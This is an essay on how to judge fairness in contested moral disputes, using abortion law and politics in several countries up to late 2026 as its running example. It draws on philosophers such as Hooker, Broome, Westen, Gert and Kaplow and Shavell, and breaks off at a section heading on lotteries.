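# Fairness and contested moral questions: how to judge whether the handling of a dispute such as abortion is fair

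## Say what is being judged

Fairness concerns how a person is treated relative to others with a stake in the same matter. Philosophers study it as part of ethics. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's views into one decision, study it as a feature of voting rules and of ways to divide things. People use the word more loosely in politics, and two people who both say "unfair" in a dispute over a moral question may be talking about different things.

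Someone who says "the abortion law is unfair" may be objecting to any of five things: how the law treats the individuals it affects, the procedure that made it, the bargain it embodies, the institution behind it and that institution's reasons, or the way someone put the question to the people deciding. Both sides of the abortion dispute have complaints of all five kinds.

### Five objects of complaint

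Most people think first of fairness to individuals. In the United States, where abortion law varies by state, Forouzan (2026) objects in *State Policy Trends Midyear Analysis* that people already face "profound gaps" in access to care and that new state restrictions compound these inequities. This complaint compares women who can get an abortion with women who cannot. Pro-life critics also compare individuals, but they see the foetus as the one treated unfairly. Since 29 April 2026, a woman in England and Wales who ends her own pregnancy, at any stage, no longer faces prosecution. The British pro-life group SPUC attacks the change in the title of *Abortion up-to-birth now law in England & Wales*. That title overstates the change, since the new law does not alter when and how health professionals may carry out abortions, as EMJ's *Women Can No Longer Be Prosecuted for Abortion in England and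 Wales* (2026) points out. But the pro-life complaint does not depend on the overstatement. On the pro-life view, a foetus near term deserves the same protection as a newborn, and the criminal law no longer gives it that protection against the woman's own act.

SPUC also has a complaint about procedure, namely that Parliament acted "with minimal legislative time and scrutiny". The group's own fact sheet, SPUC's *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026), counts against this as far as the House of Lords goes: peers debated the clause several times and refused, by 185 votes to 148, to strike it out. On the abortion-rights side, the obvious procedural grievance is Florida's. An abortion-rights measure there won 57% of the vote in 2024 and failed, because it needed 60%, as GZERO Media's *Abortion and citizenship dominate ballot initiative successes* records. Missouri supplies another. Its voters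 put a right to abortion into the state constitution in 2024, by 51.6% to 48.4% according to Ballotpedia, and the legislature then sent them a proposal to repeal it, which KFF's *Abortion on the 2026 Ballot* (2026) describes. (Missouri's 51.6% would itself have failed under Florida's rule, so anyone pressing both complaints needs to say which rule they want.)

People can object to the terms of a compromise without objecting to how it was reached. Organise Magazine's *No, abortion has not been decriminalised* (2026), from the radical left, calls the English change "partial decriminalisation at best" and objects to its inclusion in an Act that the magazine thinks otherwise damages civil rights. Until a court ruling in 2020, Polish law allowed abortion for severe foetal abnormality, after a crime, or where pregnancy threatened the woman's life or health, an arrangement known as the "abortion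 compromise". In October 2026 the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, voted to restore it, and the politician Aleksandra Leo called the vote a necessary minimum and a first step. Notes from Poland's *Parliament approves liberalisation of Poland's abortion laws* (2026) reports that President Karol Nawrocki's chief of staff responded that the president supports protecting life "from conception to natural death". Someone committed to that position would think even the old compromise allowed too much.

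The Polish case also involves a complaint about an institution. The Constitutional Tribunal that made the 2020 ruling was full of judges chosen by the then-ruling party, three of them illegitimately according to Notes from Poland. American opponents of abortion distrust courts too. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, a pro-life research group, accuses abortion advocates of using litigation to "impose abortion on pro-life states", and Wyoming's Supreme Court struck down that state's restrictions in January 2026.

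Other complaints are about the reasons people rely on. *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026) quotes Lauren Bailey of Catholics for Choice, who criticised bishops for asking Catholics to put "clerical priorities over the will of the people". The philosopher Michael Sandel offers the other side a complaint against liberals who defend permissive laws as neutral about the foetus. According to McKinnon's summary in *Issues in Political Theory*, he argues that nobody could agree to set aside the claim that abortion is murder without first judging it false.

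The last thing to judge is how the dispute is presented. Virginia's two Catholic bishops, quoted by the National Committee for a Human Life Amendment (2026), said that a "Right to Reproductive Freedom" amendment would in truth "enshrine virtually unlimited abortion at any stage of pregnancy". Axios' *Abortion rights ballot winning streak halted* (2024) reports that supporters of New York's 2024 equal rights amendment feared that its omission of the word "abortion" had confused voters. Missouri's 2026 proposal combined abortion with restrictions on gender-affirming care, so voters who wanted only one of the two could not vote for it separately (KFF, *Abortion on the Ballot in 2026*, 2026). Similar problems can arise wherever someone explains the dispute to an undecided person, whether in a newspaper, a survey question or a chatbot's answer.

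### Fairness and its neighbours

Justice is wider than fairness. It covers everything others owe a person, including what they owe regardless of how anyone else fares. Suppose a hospital takes a sleeping patient's liver, without consent, to save a stranger. The patient has suffered an injustice even if the hospital does the same to everybody. Philosophers disagree about whether the patient has also been treated unfairly. John Broome excludes absolute rights of this kind from fairness, and would treat fairness as one part of justice. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, thinks that violating such a right is unfair as well as unjust. The disagreement matters here because a woman who says that the state has commandeered her body may be making a complaint of justice that would stand even if she were compared with no one else.

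Impartiality means deciding without favour to any party. A judge can be perfectly impartial in enforcing an appalling statute. Equality is about whether people get or give up the same amount, and fairness sometimes calls for unequal shares. McMahon, in *Reasonableness and Fairness*, observes that people often accept a larger share for those who worked harder, and explains this by the greater burden those people bore. On McMahon's account, each party must make an equal concession, and other equalities matter only when their absence would be unfair.

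An abortion ban that applies to every woman in a state treats women equally, but whether it is fair depends partly on who else belongs in the comparison. Feminists such as Catharine MacKinnon compare women with men, who never carry the burden of a pregnancy, while opponents of abortion compare the foetus with a child already born, and both use the word "fair" correctly.

### Formal and substantive fairness

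How much of a complaint the two sides can examine together depends on whether it concerns formal or substantive fairness. Formal fairness is the consistent and impartial application of a rule, whatever its content. Hooker imagines a sport that bans any competitor caught betting against their own team. Pete, Betty and Carla are banned, but Joe, caught doing the same, is allowed to stay because he is so popular. Someone can see that this is unfair without having a view on whether the rule is good. Substantive fairness is fairness in the content of the rule or in the outcome. Hooker's example of a substantively unfair rule is a business club's refusal to admit Jews, which would be no fairer if the club applied it with perfect consistency.

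Hooker's lesson is that people can recognise some rules as substantively unfair before they have a theory of substantive fairness. They can do this with the club's rule because almost everyone now agrees that religion should not affect who may join. There is much less agreement about abortion. Both sides could see the inconsistency if prosecutors charged one woman and spared another who had done the same thing at the same stage of pregnancy. But when the question is whether the law should punish either woman, the two sides reach opposite verdicts on cases that each finds obvious.

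Changing a rule also compromises formal fairness, Hooker notes, because people before and after the change live under different rules. He imagines a grandson who complains that the law gave his grandfather all his wife's wealth but does not do the same for him. The complaint has some formal basis but very little weight, because the reform removed a worse unfairness between husbands and wives.

In England and Wales, for example, a woman convicted of ending her own pregnancy before the 2026 Act had a criminal record for something a woman today may do without facing prosecution. Parliament responded with a pardon, which the Lords added by 180 votes to 58. Euronews' *UK women to receive automatic pardons for past abortion convictions* (2026) reported in November that pardons would be automatic. The pardons even out the treatment of women before and after the change. Someone who thinks the new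 rule is wrong will see this as extending a mistake consistently, and formal fairness gives no grounds for rejecting that view.

### One concept, rival conceptions

Two sides that disagree this deeply about what fairness requires may still share part of what they mean by "fair". H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) describes a shared part of this kind for justice. It divides the idea into a constant part, the precept to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and a varying part, the criterion for deciding which likenesses and differences are relevant. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) adopts this division and separates the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People with opposed conceptions can still agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Their conceptions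 determine which distinctions they consider arbitrary and which balance they consider proper.

The same distinction applies to fairness. In *A General Theory of Fairness*, Hooker hypothesises that fair treatment is sensitive to the relevant differences between people and insensitive to the irrelevant ones. Both sides of the abortion dispute could accept that. They disagree about whether a foetus and a newborn are like cases, and whether dependence on another person's body is a relevant difference. The shared concept therefore defines what they are arguing about but doesn't settle who is right. A sceptic will say that such a thin concept is of little use, and Policy Exchange's *On Fairness* (2011) warned that British politicians risked reducing fairness to "fairness is whatever I believe in".

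### What the two sides disagree about

The abortion dispute is itself at least three disputes, and people can combine their answers in more ways than the two camps suggest.

One question in the abortion dispute concerns moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. Ronald Dworkin argued that an early foetus has no interests for rights to protect, because until somewhere between the 20th and the 28th week it lacks the capacity for consciousness, so nothing can go better or worse for it. He added that most opponents of abortion do not really believe a foetus has a right to life, because they accept exceptions for rape, and nobody thinks a person's right to life depends on how that person was conceived. According to Dworkin, they believe instead that human life is sacred, a conviction about intrinsic value that he thought the state should leave to individual conscience.

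Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that Dworkin was telling people what they think, despite their own plain statements to the contrary. An opponent of abortion may hold a different theory of who can have rights. McKinnon, who sets out the exchange, adds that by no means all opponents allow the exceptions. American statutes give this some support. Of the thirteen state bans that the Guttmacher Institute lists as of November 2026, only five make an exception for rape. Statutes are an imperfect guide to belief, but Dworkin's argument depends on opponents generally allowing the exceptions.

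The woman's claim over her body is separate from the question of the foetus's moral status. One can grant a foetus full moral status and still deny that it may use another person's body without her consent, much as a stranger in a hospital has no claim to a sleeping patient's liver. Opponents reply that abortion kills the foetus rather than merely withholding help. MacKinnon bases the woman's claim on equality instead. She argues that women can be men's equals only if they control their fertility, which in her view requires abortion to be available to every woman, whether or not she can afford it.

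Another question is what the law may enforce. Mario Cuomo, a Catholic governor of New York, believed that personhood begins at conception and that abortion is in general deeply wrong, but he upheld the legal right to it. His position is coherent only if an act can be deeply wrong without that being enough reason to forbid it. The philosopher Anna Elisabetta Galeotti points out that public funding through a national health service also makes opponents help pay for what they condemn, which goes beyond tolerating it.

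### Law and opinion at the end of 2026

Legislatures and courts around the world have reached nearly every combination of answers. *World's Abortion Laws*, a map kept by the Center for Reproductive Rights, an abortion-rights organisation, lists 77 countries that allow abortion on request, most commonly up to 12 weeks, and 12 countries and territories that allow it on broad social or economic grounds. Another 47 allow it to protect health, 44 allow it only to save the woman's life, and 21 prohibit it entirely. Over thirty years, more than 60 countries and territories have loosened their laws and four have tightened them: the United States, Poland, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Poland's October 2026 bills would undo part of its tightening, though Notes from Poland judged a presidential veto likely.

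In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in *Dobbs* and left the matter to the states. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, counts 13 states that prohibit abortion, 7 that set a limit within the first 18 weeks of pregnancy, 21 with a later limit, and 9, along with the District of Columbia, with no limit based on the stage of pregnancy. The Charlotte Lozier Institute counts 20 "pro-life states", 26 "abortion protection states", and four that fit neither group. Guttmacher's first two groups also total 20, but people who read only one of the lists would get a rather different idea of what had happened from those who read only the other.

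Opinion is harder to sum up than law. State votes since *Dobbs* have mostly favored abortion rights. According to KFF's *The Status of Abortion-related State Ballot Initiatives Since Dobbs* (2026), the abortion-rights side won every vote before 2024, and seven of the ten measures to protect abortion passed that year. In November 2026, Virginia and Nevada approved protections and Missouri rejected a proposed ban, while Idaho's voters kept their state's ban. Each result reflects how the people who turned out in one state voted on one text. It also reveals little about how much people care. In an October Pew Research Center poll cited by The Salt Lake Tribune, 46% of voters called abortion very important to their vote, down from 56% in 2022. Opinion also doesn't simply follow party. GZERO Media noted that Arizona, Missouri, Montana and Nevada voted for both Donald Trump and abortion rights in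 2024, and in Poland quarrels within the governing coalition delayed reform for almost three years.

### Fix the object first

Anyone asked whether an abortion law is fair should first settle which of the five objects is being judged. If the critics of Poland's tribunal are right about its judges, the 2020 ruling came from a court with no proper standing to make it. That would not show whether a ban on abortion for foetal abnormality is fair to women or to foetuses, because a properly appointed court could have handed down the same ban. Nor does a proper procedure show that a law's content is fair. Virginia's amendment won the simple majority it needed, but the vote made the bishops' objection to its content neither stronger nor weaker.

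A judgment about one thing, such as a procedure, can support a judgment about another, such as its result. A rushed procedure is some reason to examine its result more closely. One might also hold that a fair procedure makes its result fair, as people do with an honest lottery between equally deserving claimants. But someone would have to defend that claim for abortion votes, and a person who thinks the winning side has legalised killing has no reason to accept it at the outset.

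The right standard of fairness also depends on what is being judged. McMahon's standard of equal concession is a natural test for a bargain but an odd one for a prosecutor, who has nothing to concede and ought to apply the law consistently. Some disputes about what fairness means may arise only because one person is judging the Polish compromise and the other is judging how it treats a woman who is denied an abortion.

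## Check that the word "fair" adds something

Calling a statute "unfair" adds nothing if the word is only another way of saying "wrong". Sceptics have raised this worry about fairness or the related idea of equality. Some also argue that giving fairness any weight can leave everyone worse off. Others suspect that the word means whatever the speaker wants it to mean, or hold that some moral questions have no single right answer. These arguments show that people often use "fair" where another word would be clearer, but not that they should stop using it.

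### Borrowed content

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen attacked the old precept to treat likes alike, which Hart took to be the constant part of justice. Burton (1982) sets out the argument in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* before criticising it. No two people are alike in every respect, so if "alike" meant that, the precept would apply to nobody. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if that were enough, the precept would require the same treatment for everyone. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in a respect that matters morally, and nobody can tell which respects matter just by looking at the people, without a standard that settles who should get what.

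Westen argues that once they have the standard, they can apply it to each person in turn. If it gives women a right to abortion, a particular woman has that right because of the standard, and comparing her with other women adds nothing. Westen concludes that lawyers and philosophers should give up the rhetoric of equality, since it also causes confusion and logical mistakes.

The argument applies to fairness with little change. Hooker's hypothesis that fair treatment is sensitive to relevant differences has the same gap, because someone still has to decide which differences are relevant. Policy Exchange tried to fill it by proposing that fairness is a special kind of proportionality. That helps somewhat with pay and taxes. But two people could both accept proportionality and be no closer to agreeing about abortion if one thinks a foetus has a full claim to life and the other thinks it has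 none.

Ordinary speakers use "fair" for whatever they think right overall. Hooker illustrates this with a medicine that two people want. If one would benefit more, and nothing else matters, it is "fair" for her to have it. If the medicine belongs to the other person, whose mother gave it to him, and ownership outweighs the greater benefit, it is "fair" for him to keep it. But if he needs to make up for having negligently injured her, it may be "fair" for her to have it after all. Used this way, "fair" describes whatever the strongest reasons support, so fairness can never count against doing the right thing. Hooker thinks this usage is common and unfortunate, since English already has "morally right" and "morally justified".

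Hooker also rejects the opposite view, that fairness is nothing more than formal fairness. An official could apply the rule "Be substantively unfair" with perfect consistency, and any formal fairness in doing so would be worthless. So fairness involves more than consistency, but it is only part of morality. This answers people who equate fairness with either one, but Westen could still say that this part of morality is just another standard and doesn't need to be called "fairness".

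Burton responds that Westen's method would eliminate rights as well. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words alone don't determine whether it covers hanging the state governor in effigy. They don't even determine whether it covers hanging the governor, though nobody doubts that it doesn't. A court has to decide whether each act is relevantly like giving a speech against the governor or relevantly like hanging one's spouse, which means treating like cases alike. If depending on outside premises makes equality empty, it makes rights empty too, and not much legal reasoning would survive. This is a good reason to distrust Westen's method, but it doesn't show what equality contributes.

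Other replies come closer to that. *In Defense of Equality* argues that Westen proved only that equality is insufficient by itself, and that without the concept of equality, treating people differently would not matter. Peters, another law professor, agrees with Westen that the traditional precept is a tautology, but identifies a different principle that is not: the way one person is treated can itself be a reason to treat another the same way.

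Suppose the law lets a prosecutor charge people for a minor offence or let them off, and either choice would be acceptable. Two women have committed the offence in identical circumstances. The prosecutor spares one because he plays golf with her father, and charges the other. The second woman has no right to leniency, and charging her is unobjectionable if we consider her case alone. Her complaint depends on how the prosecutor treated the first woman.

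Westen could answer that a further standard forbids prosecutors to favour their friends' daughters. According to Burton, Westen accepts that some rights involve comparisons and insists only that the standard, not the comparison, determines the result. The two sides then disagree about little except vocabulary. Some standards are about how people fare relative to one another, and "unfair" is the ordinary English word for breaking one of them.

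### Can fairness make everyone worse off?

A different complaint is that fairness has content but caring about it is harmful. *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) argues that governments should judge legal policies only by their effects on people's well-being. According to the paper, anyone who also gives weight to fairness must sometimes prefer a policy that is worse for everyone. That would violate the Pareto principle, which ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it.

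They begin with the simple case in which everyone is in the same position, for example where every driver is equally likely to injure or be injured and faces the same costs. Suppose someone chooses rule A because it is fairer, although rule B would produce greater overall well-being. Since their positions are identical, everyone would gain equally from B, so choosing A leaves everyone worse off.

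The general proof drops the assumption of identical positions. Kaplow and Shavell's example is corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims.

1. Imagine a regime, Fair, in which wrongdoers compensate victims. In another regime, Unfair, wrongdoers pay higher fines to the state instead, and social insurance looks after the victims. Every individual is exactly as well off in one as in the other. If fairness has any weight of its own, Fair ranks above Unfair.
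2. Now imagine Unfair-II, which is the same as Unfair except that it costs slightly less to administer. Everyone gets an equal share of the saving, perhaps a penny each.
3. Unfair-II is just as unfair as Unfair. If fairness matters more than infinitesimally, a penny each is not enough to make up for a large unfairness, so Fair still ranks above Unfair-II.
4. But each person's well-being in Unfair-II equals their well-being in Fair plus a penny. Everyone is better off in Unfair-II, and a person who ranks Fair above it has violated the Pareto principle.

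The proof is valid, and Chang (2000) does not dispute that in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. But the proof covers less than Kaplow and Shavell's title suggests. They set aside notions of fairness that concern only how income or well-being is distributed, because their approach already allows for these. Someone who complains that an abortion ban leaves poor women much worse off than rich women, who can travel, may be making that kind of complaint. The proof applies to people who care about something besides how well off people are, such as who pays whom or whether officials enforced a rule consistently.

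Chang's reply starts from the fact that welfare economics counts every satisfaction, whatever its source. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that the mere presence of a small minority distresses them. If the majority is large enough, adding up satisfactions could favour removing the minority. The economist Amartya Sen compared two societies of two people each, which have the same levels of satisfaction and so can't be told apart by those levels alone. In the first, the state has moved some wealth from the richer person to the poorer. In the second, one person gets the same gain from torturing the other.

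R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering involved. Chang answers that if we imagine enough Nazis and few enough victims, the Nazis' desires would outweigh the suffering without being any more intense. In Chang's view, a liberal theory would leave the satisfaction of such preferences out of social welfare.

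But leaving preferences out creates a new risk of overriding something that everyone wants. Sen had argued that even a minimal liberal right could conflict with the Pareto principle. Chang therefore proposes a theory with several principles, in which an option that everyone prefers takes priority and fairness matters only where preferences conflict. Following such a theory never requires making everyone worse off. Under it, Unfair-II ranks first, Fair second and Unfair third.

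Kaplow and Shavell object that on this theory any amount of unfairness is acceptable if everyone gains a billionth of a cent. They had assumed that no one who took fairness seriously would accept that. The result looks less odd if a complaint of unfairness belongs to a person, who can waive it, than if fairness is a quantity traded against money. Once even the person with the complaint prefers Unfair-II, there is no one on whose behalf to insist on Fair, however small the gain. Chang similarly says that fairness principles apply when they protect someone willing to invoke them. So the objection fails wherever everyone affected can speak for themselves.

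Abortion is not such a case. The Pareto principle applies when "everyone" prefers an option, and the two sides disagree about whether "everyone" includes the foetus, which cannot state a preference or waive a complaint. Chang's filter has the same problem. A supporter of abortion rights may want to discount an opponent's preference as a wish to control strangers' lives. The opponent will reply that she is speaking for a victim, and that nobody discounts a bystander's wish to prevent a murder.

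### According to whom?

In *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a dialogue by a writer on artificial intelligence, three people find a pie in a forest. Yancy thinks a fair division is a third each. Zaire, who is hungry, says it is half for Zaire and a quarter for each of the others. Xannon also favours thirds, but wants to settle the dispute fairly by averaging everyone's proposals, which would give Zaire 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each.

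Zaire rejects this because two of the three proposals are Xannon's and Yancy's. Yancy rejects it because it rewards Zaire for asking for more. A reader pointed out in the comments that Zaire could do even better by claiming the whole pie, since the average would then give him 5/9, more than the half he originally wanted. Averaging opinions about fairness is itself a way of dividing the pie, and people can object to it as they can to any other.

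More basically, Xannon thinks fairness must exist in people's opinions, since it is not written on the stars. Yancy answers that a society in which everyone agreed to give men twice as much pie as women would still be unfair. Zaire asks why Yancy doesn't just say "equal division" and drop the word "fair".

Yudkowsky returned to the pie in *By Which It May Be Judged*, where Zaire now wants all of it. Yudkowsky argues that "fair" cannot mean "what everyone thinks is fair", because that definition is circular, like defining a number as whatever anyone thinks is a number. People need some prior idea of what they are discussing, and for Yudkowsky that idea has to do with equal division, at least when nobody has a special claim to the pie, such as having baked it.

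Commenters on the dialogue had already found cases where equal shares look wrong. It would be absurd to give everyone on Earth the same amount of insulin. And if all three travellers have been poisoned, and only a whole pie will cure anyone, giving each a third means they all die. The later post can handle the poisoning case, because it treats equal division there as a mistake about what equity requires and suggests a random draw instead. The insulin case is harder to reconcile with a simple rule of equal shares, because it depends on need, which was Zaire's original argument.

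The post gives three possible reasons for a disagreement about fairness: people may reason badly from the same principles, be wrong about the situation, or use the word to mean different things. One of its examples of the second is thinking that Zaire has no experiences and no ethical value. Opponents of abortion think supporters of permissive laws make the same mistake about the foetus. But the two sides could agree on what a foetus can feel at twelve weeks and still disagree about its value, so the abortion dispute does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

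Two readers then argued over whether calling something "fair" requires saying according to whom. One said that "delicious" does require this, because everyone understands it to mean delicious to somebody, but "fair" does not. Asking what Zaire calls fair is a question about how Zaire uses the word. The other replied that people's ideas of fairness vary just as their ideas of beauty do, and that nothing in Yudkowsky's definition gives Zaire a reason to adopt it. Calling a division fair also implies that people should accept it, so anyone who defines "fair" seems to be grabbing power in a way that a geometer defining a triangle is not.

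The first reader had the stronger argument about relativity. People disagree about whether the Earth is more than 6,000 years old, but its age does not depend on what anyone believes. The second reader ended up making a more modest point, that even with a precise definition of fairness, someone still has to get the people who decide to care about it. That is true, but failing to persuade Zaire does not make his division fair.

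Zaire also can't mean just anything by "fair". "I'm hungry" can at least support a claim about fairness, even if the claim is a bad one, because the same reason would favour Yancy if Yancy were the hungry one. "I want it all" can't support such a claim unless Zaire would accept the same reason from the others.

### What "this law is unfair" asserts

Philosophers disagree about what moral statements such as "this law is unfair" mean. A realist thinks the sentence states a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks about it, namely that the law treats some people worse than others and no difference between them justifies this. Yancy talks like a realist about the society that gives men more pie. A relativist thinks the sentence is true or false only relative to some set of standards, usually those of the speaker or the speaker's society. An expressivist thinks the speaker uses the sentence mainly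 to express disapproval of how the law treats some people compared with others, and to invite the listener to share that disapproval, rather than to describe anything.

Suppose an opponent of abortion calls a permissive law unfair and a supporter denies it. A realist would say that they contradict each other and at least one is mistaken, but would still have to explain how to find out which. A simple relativist would say that both may be speaking truly, each by their own standards, but it is then hard to explain why they think they disagree. An expressivist can explain the disagreement as a clash of attitudes, like that between a couple who want to live in different cities, but has more trouble explaining how either side could be mistaken.

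Someone judging a law does not have to settle this first, because "unfair" can differ from "wrong" on each reading. A society can have separate standards for the two, and a person can disapprove of a difference in treatment without disapproving of the treatment itself. But the choice of reading does affect what counts as evidence. A survey that asks people whether an answer is fair measures their opinions, and only a rather simple form of relativism would treat those opinions as settling the matter.

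### Questions without a single answer

In *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, Bernard Gert (2010) holds that most moral questions have a unique correct answer but a few, including abortion, do not. He thought that philosophers had overlooked this position and tended to assume that every moral question has one or that none does. No informed, rational and impartial person would deny that torturing someone to entertain sadists is wrong. But such people may disagree about some other moral questions, just as they disagree about who was the best hitter in baseball history.

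Gert's main example is a motorway speed limit of 100, 110 or 120 kilometres per hour. Raising the limit gives millions of drivers a little more freedom but causes more deaths. If each increase of 10 kilometres per hour caused 10,000 more deaths a year, Gert thinks every informed rational person would choose the lowest limit. If it caused far fewer, they would disagree, because they rank lost lives against lost freedom differently and more than one ranking is rational.

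People may also disagree about what would happen if everyone knew they could break a certain rule, or about what a rule covers, such as whether withdrawing treatment counts as killing. Gert thinks the source of disagreement most relevant to abortion is whom morality protects, and how much. Some people think the rule against killing does not protect a foetus at all, some think protection grows as the foetus develops, and some think the foetus is fully protected from the start. Gert thinks an impartial rational person could hold the last view without relying on religion.

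If Gert is right, there is no single correct answer to whether a law is unfair to the foetus when the answer depends on how much protection a foetus is due. The same goes for "this ban is unfair to women" when the speaker assumes that the foetus is due little or no protection. Neither speaker would be making a mistake. An abortion law may still be unfair, and some complaints about it may be better than others. Informed people can rule out some positions, and a complaint about biased enforcement does not depend on the status of the foetus.

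Gert also argues that all citizens should take part in political decisions, because moral questions often have no single right answer. If they always had one, it would make sense to hand decisions to whoever was most likely to know it, as Plato proposed. Gert's argument makes a fair procedure more important, but he goes too far in claiming that only a theory like his supports democracy. A person can believe that the question of abortion has one right answer and still prefer a vote, because she does not trust any ruler to find it.

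The argument also depends on what makes an answer correct. Gert argues that because informed, rational and impartial people could disagree, there is no unique answer. A realist in the sense given above would say that one of those people might be wrong. (Gert uses "moral realism" more narrowly, for the view that empirical facts alone settle every moral question.) Neither side can treat Gert's position as neutral. To accept it, a person who believes that abortion kills someone with a full right to life would have to grant that those who disagree have made no moral error, and so would a person who believes that forced pregnancy is a grave wrong.

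### Name the comparison

Much of the scepticism about the word "fair" can be answered by requiring a fairness complaint to compare people. Someone who calls a law unfair should be able to say who fares worse than whom. If the complaint would stay exactly the same when the other person's treatment changed and the complainant's did not, it is about something other than fairness.

A law can be wrong without being unfair. Suppose a legislature orders every adult, including its own members, to spend an hour a week copying out the telephone directory, and then destroys the copies. The law wastes each person's time, and requiring everyone else to do the same doesn't reduce that waste. An hour may be harder for a busy parent to spare than for a retired person, and the parent could fairly complain about that. But the main objection would remain even if the hour were equally hard for everyone to spare.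 Kaplow and Shavell could condemn this law without appealing to fairness, since everyone would be better off without it.

A law can also be applied unfairly when its content is not wrong. A country sets its speed limit at 110, which on Gert's view is one of several reasonable choices. A police officer fines strangers who drive at 130 and waves friends through. A stranger who is fined has broken a reasonable law and received the normal penalty. The only complaint is that the officer spares his friends, and it would disappear if he fined them too. Both sides of the abortion dispute can use the test. An inspector might close abortion clinics for faults that he overlooks in dental surgeries, or the police might enforce a noise rule only against anti-abortion protesters. One can object to either without having a view on abortion.

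The test is only a first step. Zaire can pass it by naming a comparison, but so can anyone who resents a neighbour's higher salary. Both still have to show that the difference in treatment needs a justification and lacks one.

Hooker would say that the test also leaves something out. Suppose a man promises to pay Jack £50 and Jill £50, has the money, and burns it. On John Broome's theory, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so the man has treated Jack and Jill fairly as well as equally. *Treating Broome Fairly* compares this kind of judgment to the claim that two people are equally rich, which nobody can check by looking at only one person's money. Hooker thinks the man has been fair to each of them compared with the other, but has not been fair to either, because he gave neither what he owed them.

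The test follows Broome's usage here, partly for a reason Hooker supplies. We can already say that the man broke a promise and cheated Jack. If "unfair" covers that too, it becomes harder to tell when someone is complaining about how one person was treated compared with another. Those who prefer Hooker's wider usage can keep it, as long as they make clear that Jack's complaint would be the same if Jill did not exist.

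The test gives a more surprising result for abortion itself. If the law stopped protecting newborns, opponents of abortion who compare the foetus with a newborn would not be satisfied, because they would think the law now permitted two kinds of killing. If the state found some way to use men's bodies as heavily as pregnancy uses women's, the inequality that MacKinnon objects to would shrink, but a woman who believes that nobody may use her body without her consent would object as strongly as before. Many people on both sides use the comparison to support a complaint that equal treatment would not remove.

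## Weigh the claims of the people affected

Once a complaint names a comparison, someone has to judge how strong each person's claim is. Perhaps the best-known method, which John Broome set out in his 1990 essay "Fairness", is to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. This works well for debts and shared profits but much less well for abortion, because the two sides disagree about who has a claim.

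### Broome's steps

The first step is to separate claims from other reasons for giving a person something. *Fairness as comparative desert* (Wu, 2022) illustrates the three kinds of reason that Broome recognises. A parent who wins a laptop in a raffle might give it to a daughter who can design games on it for her brother, because that does the most good. A traveller lost in the desert who bought the last bottle of water has a right to it, and that right, which philosophers call a side constraint, directly settles who decides what happens to the water. The third kind of reason is a claim. If a seven-year-old and an eighteen-year-old survive a shipwreck with one life preserver, the child's greater need gives her a claim to it. The teenager owes it to the child to take that need into account, but the need alone doesn't settle who should get the life preserver, since the teenager may have a claim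 too.

The next step is to set the strength of each claim. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) describe two partners who must divide the 20 units of money their project is worth. Anna worked on it one day a week and Beta worked three, so their claims have strengths of 1 and 3. The money is divided in proportion to these strengths. Anna gets 1/4, or 5 units, and Beta gets 3/4, or 15 units.

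Some goods lose their value when people cut them up. If Anna and Beta had made a single sculpture, then on the usual reading of Broome they should hold a lottery weighted by the same fractions, giving Anna a 1/4 chance of getting the sculpture and Beta a 3/4 chance.

### Does fairness require using up the good?

In another of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are for different amounts but equally strong, since Romeo has as much reason to repay one man as the other. If he pays them 10 and 30, each gets half of what he is owed. If he pays them 5 and 15 and keeps the other 20, each gets a quarter. On Broome's theory, the two divisions are equally fair because both men get the same proportion of what they are owed. Paying them nothing would be just as fair, as with the man who burned the money he had promised to Jack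 and Jill.

Christian Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome thinks claims create two requirements, one to satisfy them and one to satisfy them proportionally, and that only the second is a matter of fairness. On this view, Romeo would wrong both men by holding money back, but he would not be unfair to either.

Ben Saunders, whom Wintein and Heilmann quote, shares Hooker's objection to this kind of result. Hooker wants fairness itself to require "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims".

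Wintein and Heilmann turn this demand into a formula for being "absolutely fair". They call Abram's claim absolute, because Romeo owes him the full 20 whatever he owes anyone else. Anna's claim on the project is only "notional", because her share of the money depends on Beta's claim. Anna and Beta as a group do have an absolute claim to the whole 20. Under the formula, the person dividing the good must satisfy absolute claims as far as possible, without giving anyone more than they have a claim to, and must satisfy individual claims in proportion to their strength. If she can't do both, absolute claims come first, and she then gets as close to proportionality as she can.

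The two requirements conflict if Romeo has 80, enough to pay both debts, but Abram's claim is twice as strong as Benvolio's because he needs the money more. Under strict proportionality, Romeo would repay Abram's 20 in full, give Benvolio only 30 of his 60, and keep the remaining 30. Under the formula, he pays both debts in full, which avoids this absurd result. Now suppose Romeo also owes Capulet 40 and still has only 80. Weighting the debts by strength would give Abram 22.86, more than Romeo owes him. Abram therefore gets 20. Benvolio and Capulet have equally strong claims, so they divide the remaining 60 in proportion to their debts, with 36 going to Benvolio and 24 to Capulet.

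The formula handles debts well, but Wintein and Heilmann assume without argument that fairness has an absolute side. Everyone in this debate agrees that Romeo should pay out all of his 40, so they disagree only about how widely to use the word "unfair". Wintein and Heilmann have also applied the formula only to divisible goods, so it offers no direct help with a pregnancy, which either continues or ends.

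### Lotteries and their critics

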